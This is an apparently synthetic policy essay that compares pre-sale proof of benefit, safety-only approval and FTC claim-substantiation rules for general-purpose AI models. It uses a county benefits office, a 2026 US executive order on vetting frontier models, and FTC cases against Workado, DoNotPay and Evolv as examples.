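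Records of use can reveal changes that nobody announced. The office could store the model version, the suggestion and the adviser's final answer for each question, then have specialists grade a random sample every month. The records might show that advisers have started using the model to draft appeals, which the trial didn't cover, or that they now accept suggestions without reading the rules. They can't show whether the model still helps, because they don't include answers from advisers working without it. The office could keep measuring that by withholding the model from a small random share of questions, if advisers will tolerate this.

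Methods for this kind of follow-up are immature. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review, notes repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Trials have firmer rules. SPIRIT-AI, a standard for medical AI trial protocols, already requires plans for handling model updates, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. An effectiveness claim could include a similar plan that lists which changes trigger which checks.

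The expiry date is a safeguard against changes that no one notices, such as advisers gradually trusting the model more. Twelve months is arbitrary. An office whose supplier updates the model every few weeks might choose three months, and one that runs a fixed version on its own computers might choose two years.

### Does this bring back the intended use?

A critic could object that a claim that names a task, users and a comparator is an indication under another name. General-purpose models have no fixed intended use, and writing one for them seems an odd way to solve that problem.

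An effectiveness claim resembles an intended use because evidence of benefit always comes from a specific use. But the maker sets the intended use, which limits what it may sell the product for, whereas anyone with evidence can make an effectiveness claim. A county can make one about a model whose developer has never thought about food benefits, and another county can publish a trial that contradicts it, without the developer having to change what it sells. If a use has no claim, that means it is untested, not that it is forbidden or outside the product's purpose.

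The critic's better point is that people use these models for so many things that even thousands of narrow claims would leave most uses without evidence. That is true, but a claim doesn't have to be narrow. In the office work example, the developer couldn't make a broad claim because the gains varied so much between families. If the standard deviation had been 3 points instead of 12, the interval for the next family would have run from about 1 to 15 points, and the developer could fairly have claimed a benefit across all 60 families, including the 50 it never tested. To learn that the gains varied so little, it would have needed larger trials than the county's, because chance alone would make the results of trials that size vary by more than 4 points.

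## Proof before release or support for claims

Larger trials cost money, and neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to run them. Some people want developers to prove that a model is beneficial before selling it, as drug makers must. Others want regulators to check only for danger, or to leave the market alone. US advertising law lets companies sell most products without permission but requires evidence for the claims they make about them.

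### Proof before sale

People have been calling for an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017, usually out of concern for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. His example of a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, argues for testing the benefits of AI products as well as their harms. Any AI product will do some harm, so a regulator has to decide whether the benefits outweigh it, which requires measuring both. Doctors accept chemotherapy's side effects because it treats cancer, but nobody would accept them from a cold remedy. Developers' own safety tests look only for weaknesses, so they don't measure benefit.

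The argument for requiring proof before sale is that a company has much more reason to produce evidence when it can't sell its product without permission than when the product is already earning money. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. This record casts doubt on the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty about AI devices in return for monitoring after sale.

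Drug makers had little reason to find out how their products worked until a regulator demanded evidence. The AI Now Institute expects that demanding evidence would have a similar effect on AI companies, which keep much of what they know to themselves.

The history of drug law supports the point about timing, because Congress first tried policing claims and then decided that this wasn't enough. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky describes Clark Stanley, who sold snake oil at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Government chemists found in 1916 that his liniment was mostly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine. At that time, the federal government could punish a false label but couldn't keep an untested medicine off the market. When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, it also moved oversight of drug marketing from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the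 US consumer protection agency, to the FDA.

Proof before sale is expensive, as Javorsky acknowledges. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold. Officials get the blame for approving a bad drug but seldom for delaying a good one, and small companies often can't afford the process without a large partner. Regulation can't explain the whole decline, which began 12 years before the effectiveness rule and happened partly because researchers found the easier drugs first. But even a small part of that decline would be a serious setback in AI, where products last months.

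Javorsky also overstates what approval shows by describing it as proof that a drug is at least as good as existing treatments. US law doesn't generally require that proof, and Wegovy's maker only had to show that the drug worked better than a placebo. A school that bought an "approved" AI tutor might still not know whether it was better than the software the school already had.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and it thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications much better than the models underneath them. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, and its maker is less likely to make specific, testable claims. For the models themselves, the institute suggests mandatory documentation and ideas borrowed from financial regulation. In effect, it argues for demanding proof from companies that sell applications such as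 recruitment or tutoring tools.

### Approval for safety alone

A useless model mostly wastes its buyer's time and money, and the buyer can cancel, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill people who have never used it. On this view, the state should concentrate on dangers to third parties and let customers decide what is useful. A safety test also doesn't need an intended use, since an evaluator can check whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons regardless of what the developer says the model is for.

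*Certified Safe* (2024) develops such a scheme in detail, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The scheme would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold.

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the security measures, and the regulator decides whether training may begin.
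2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

None of these steps addresses whether the model helps anyone. Aircraft certification is much the same, because an airline can judge for itself whether a plane suits its routes. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements, or reliable experiments for all of them.

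Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation fits the most advanced AI. They define it as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide what the company may do next. For drugs, it relies on conditions that people rarely notice. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Regulators can also see who is developing and testing drugs, partly because there are few enough companies to track and insurers won't pay for unlisted products.

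AI meets these conditions poorly. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools may change its risks, and it's unclear when the result counts as a new product needing its own approval. The company that deploys a model may know too little about it to test it properly. There are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. A developer might also train a model in secret or abroad, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators could detect them.

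Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of risk indicators the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI. They stress that they haven't shown approval to be impossible, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Approval could suit AI better as evaluators learn from lighter rules, such as incident reporting.

Their paper is about danger, and its objections apply differently to benefit. The product is harder to define, because even a different prompt can change how much a model helps. But benefit is easier to measure than danger. Nobody can run a trial with a large sample of AI catastrophes, whereas researchers in Los Angeles needed only 125 caseworkers to measure how chatbot suggestions affected their accuracy. So the difficulty of measuring effectiveness is a poor reason to regulate only safety, at least when somebody has named a use.

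### How the United States vets its leading models

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

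The order doesn't call for developers to provide any evidence of benefit. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but doesn't require anyone to show that these tools reduce breaches.

Later events made the word "voluntary" look doubtful. The Brennan Center (2026) reported that within two weeks of the order, the government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic found the ban so hard to apply that it shut the model down for everyone. Access returned weeks later with tighter safeguards. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations the government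 had vetted.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July that this amounts to a "licensing system in disguise". It dislikes FDA-style approval, but points out that the FDA at least has to work within a law, give technical reasons and allow appeals. No one outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough. Cato wants Congress to write clear rules limited to significant risks.

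Cato's evidence supports the complaint about unclear standards better than its claim that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation. By Cato's account, Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that the model was safe. The Fable case therefore shows that cooperation doesn't protect a company, but it is little evidence of what happens to one that refuses.

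The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are quite different, says in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order creates preapproval in practice. Just Security adds that the president couldn't lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute authorizing it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, because a proper mandatory system would also need a government benchmark that can detect dangerous models.

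CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some proposed bills would require testing before release.

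Publishing the benchmark would address only part of Cato's complaint. Even if the government knew exactly how much Fable increased the risk of a serious cyberattack, it would still have to decide whether the increase was acceptable. That depends partly on what hospitals, banks and software firms lose when the model is unavailable, which a safety test doesn't measure. The AI Now Institute's argument therefore applies even to a regime designed only to prevent disasters, although rough estimates of benefit might be enough.

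### Support for claims

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must already have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. If an advertisement cites tests, the company must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors including the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. For scientific and technical claims, the FTC usually asks for competent and reliable evidence, meaning tests that qualified people have run and judged objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

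The FTC requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. A company that guesses its product's accuracy and happens to be right has still broken the rule, because customers assume that a stated figure is based on evidence. The FTC doesn't have to prove the claim false or decide what the product is for.

Three recent cases concern claims about what an AI product could do. The middle columns give the FTC's allegations.

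| Company and product | Claim | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | Built to classify academic writing; 53% accurate on general text in independent testing | 2025 order: no accuracy claims without evidence, and a notice to customers |
| DoNotPay, an online legal service | A "robot lawyer" that could stand in for a human one | No test of whether its work matched a lawyer's | Final order in 2025: $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
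| Evolv, a security scanner used in schools | Detects weapons, ignores harmless items, and beats metal detectors on accuracy | Missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing; a more sensitive setting produced 50% false alarms | 2024 settlement: no unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |

All three companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence at trial. The cases still show how much a regulator can do with a specific claim, because each company had already stated several of the parts that an effectiveness claim needs. Workado gave a percentage without limiting it to the kind of text its detector was built for. DoNotPay chose a human lawyer as the comparator but didn't compare its service with one. Evolv's scanner could catch more weapons or raise fewer false alarms, but Evolv promised both in its advertising.

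Policy has since shifted, though not clearly on this point. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed product reviews from little user input. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with the tool, such as posting fake reviews, rather than whether it worked as advertised. The Workado case began under the same administration, in April 2025, which suggests that the retreat didn't extend to unsupported accuracy claims.

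Claims law is cheap and leaves companies free to release new products, but enforcement comes late and penalties can be small. Suppose an unsupported claim earns a company an extra $2 million and the FTC catches one such claim in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make such claims unprofitable on average, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation. Workado's order included no fine. According to the AI Now Institute, the FTC's budget was $430 million in 2023 and the FDA's was $7.2 billion in 2024, though both budgets also cover much other work.

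Requiring support for claims also mainly protects customers. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between an AI system's users, who buy it, and its subjects, the people they use it on. A student accused of cheating because a teacher relied on a poor detector never saw the advertisement for it. An order against the seller may prevent later accusations, but it doesn't help a student who has already failed the course.

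### The provider that promises nothing

Suppose a developer sells access to a chatbot for $20 a month with the slogan "Ask it anything". The developer publishes no test scores or examples, and states in its terms of service that answers may be wrong. The county office from the earlier example buys 80 accounts for its benefits advisers.

The FTC would have little basis for a case. "Ask it anything" is literally true, and a court would probably treat any further meaning as puffery, vague boasting that no reasonable customer relies on. A seller can also sometimes mislead by saying nothing. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC reasoned that offering a product for sale may imply that it is reasonably fit for its intended uses. That reasoning works for a tractor, but it depends on an intended use, which this chatbot lacks.

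Supporters of claims law can answer that developers who stay silent will lose customers. If buyers assume that a developer with good evidence would publish it, they will treat silence as a bad sign and choose a competitor that has run a trial. Economists call this unravelling, because the maker of the best product discloses its evidence first, then the maker of the next best, until only the makers of the worst stay silent. It depends on buyers who notice the silence and can't easily form an opinion in other ways. Chatbot buyers form opinions by trying the product, and those opinions can be badly wrong. The software developers in METR's study thought that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and the Los Angeles caseworkers could hardly tell accurate suggestions from inaccurate ones. An AI developer can also publish truthful benchmark scores, which sound like evidence of benefit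 even though the developer has not claimed any.

Supporters of proof before sale could have the regulator refuse permission until the developer names a use. The developer would then name an easy one, such as drafting emails, and prove the chatbot effective for it. The county's advisers would be using the chatbot off-label from the start unless the regulator also banned every other use, which would mean policing what people type. The draft EU guidelines try to discourage developers from leaving the intended use unstated by treating broadly marketed systems as intended for high-risk uses, but the resulting duties don't include proof of benefit.

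The AI Now Institute's preference for regulating applications suggests a better answer, which is to ask the county for evidence. The developer named no task, but the county did when it gave the chatbot to people who advise on food benefits. It knows the advisers, the questions and how well the office managed before. It could reasonably be required to show some evidence before relying on the chatbot, and more if mistakes could cause families to lose their benefits. The developer would have to supply what the county can't find out alone, such as which version the county is using and when that version will change. This makes a public office, rather than a rich company, pay for the trial, so counties would need to share trials or make the developer pay for one as a condition of purchase.

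A provider that makes no claims poses no problem for people who want approval for safety alone, because a test for dangerous capabilities works the same way whatever is on the provider's website. They would leave the county to judge whether the chatbot is worth $1,600 a month. But they assume that a useless product mostly hurts its buyer. Here, most of the harm falls on a family that gets wrong advice about food benefits and didn't choose the chatbot.

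The case is hardest when no county is involved and someone at home with chest pain types a question into the same chatbot. The developer has claimed nothing, and no institution has chosen this use or could run a trial of it. A regulator could still require the developer to test for dangerous answers to foreseeable questions like this one, as the FDA's discussion paper suggests for medical devices. Passing would show that the chatbot usually tells people with chest pain to get help. Only a trial would show whether they get help sooner than they would have without the chatbot, and none of the three approaches makes anyone responsible for running one.
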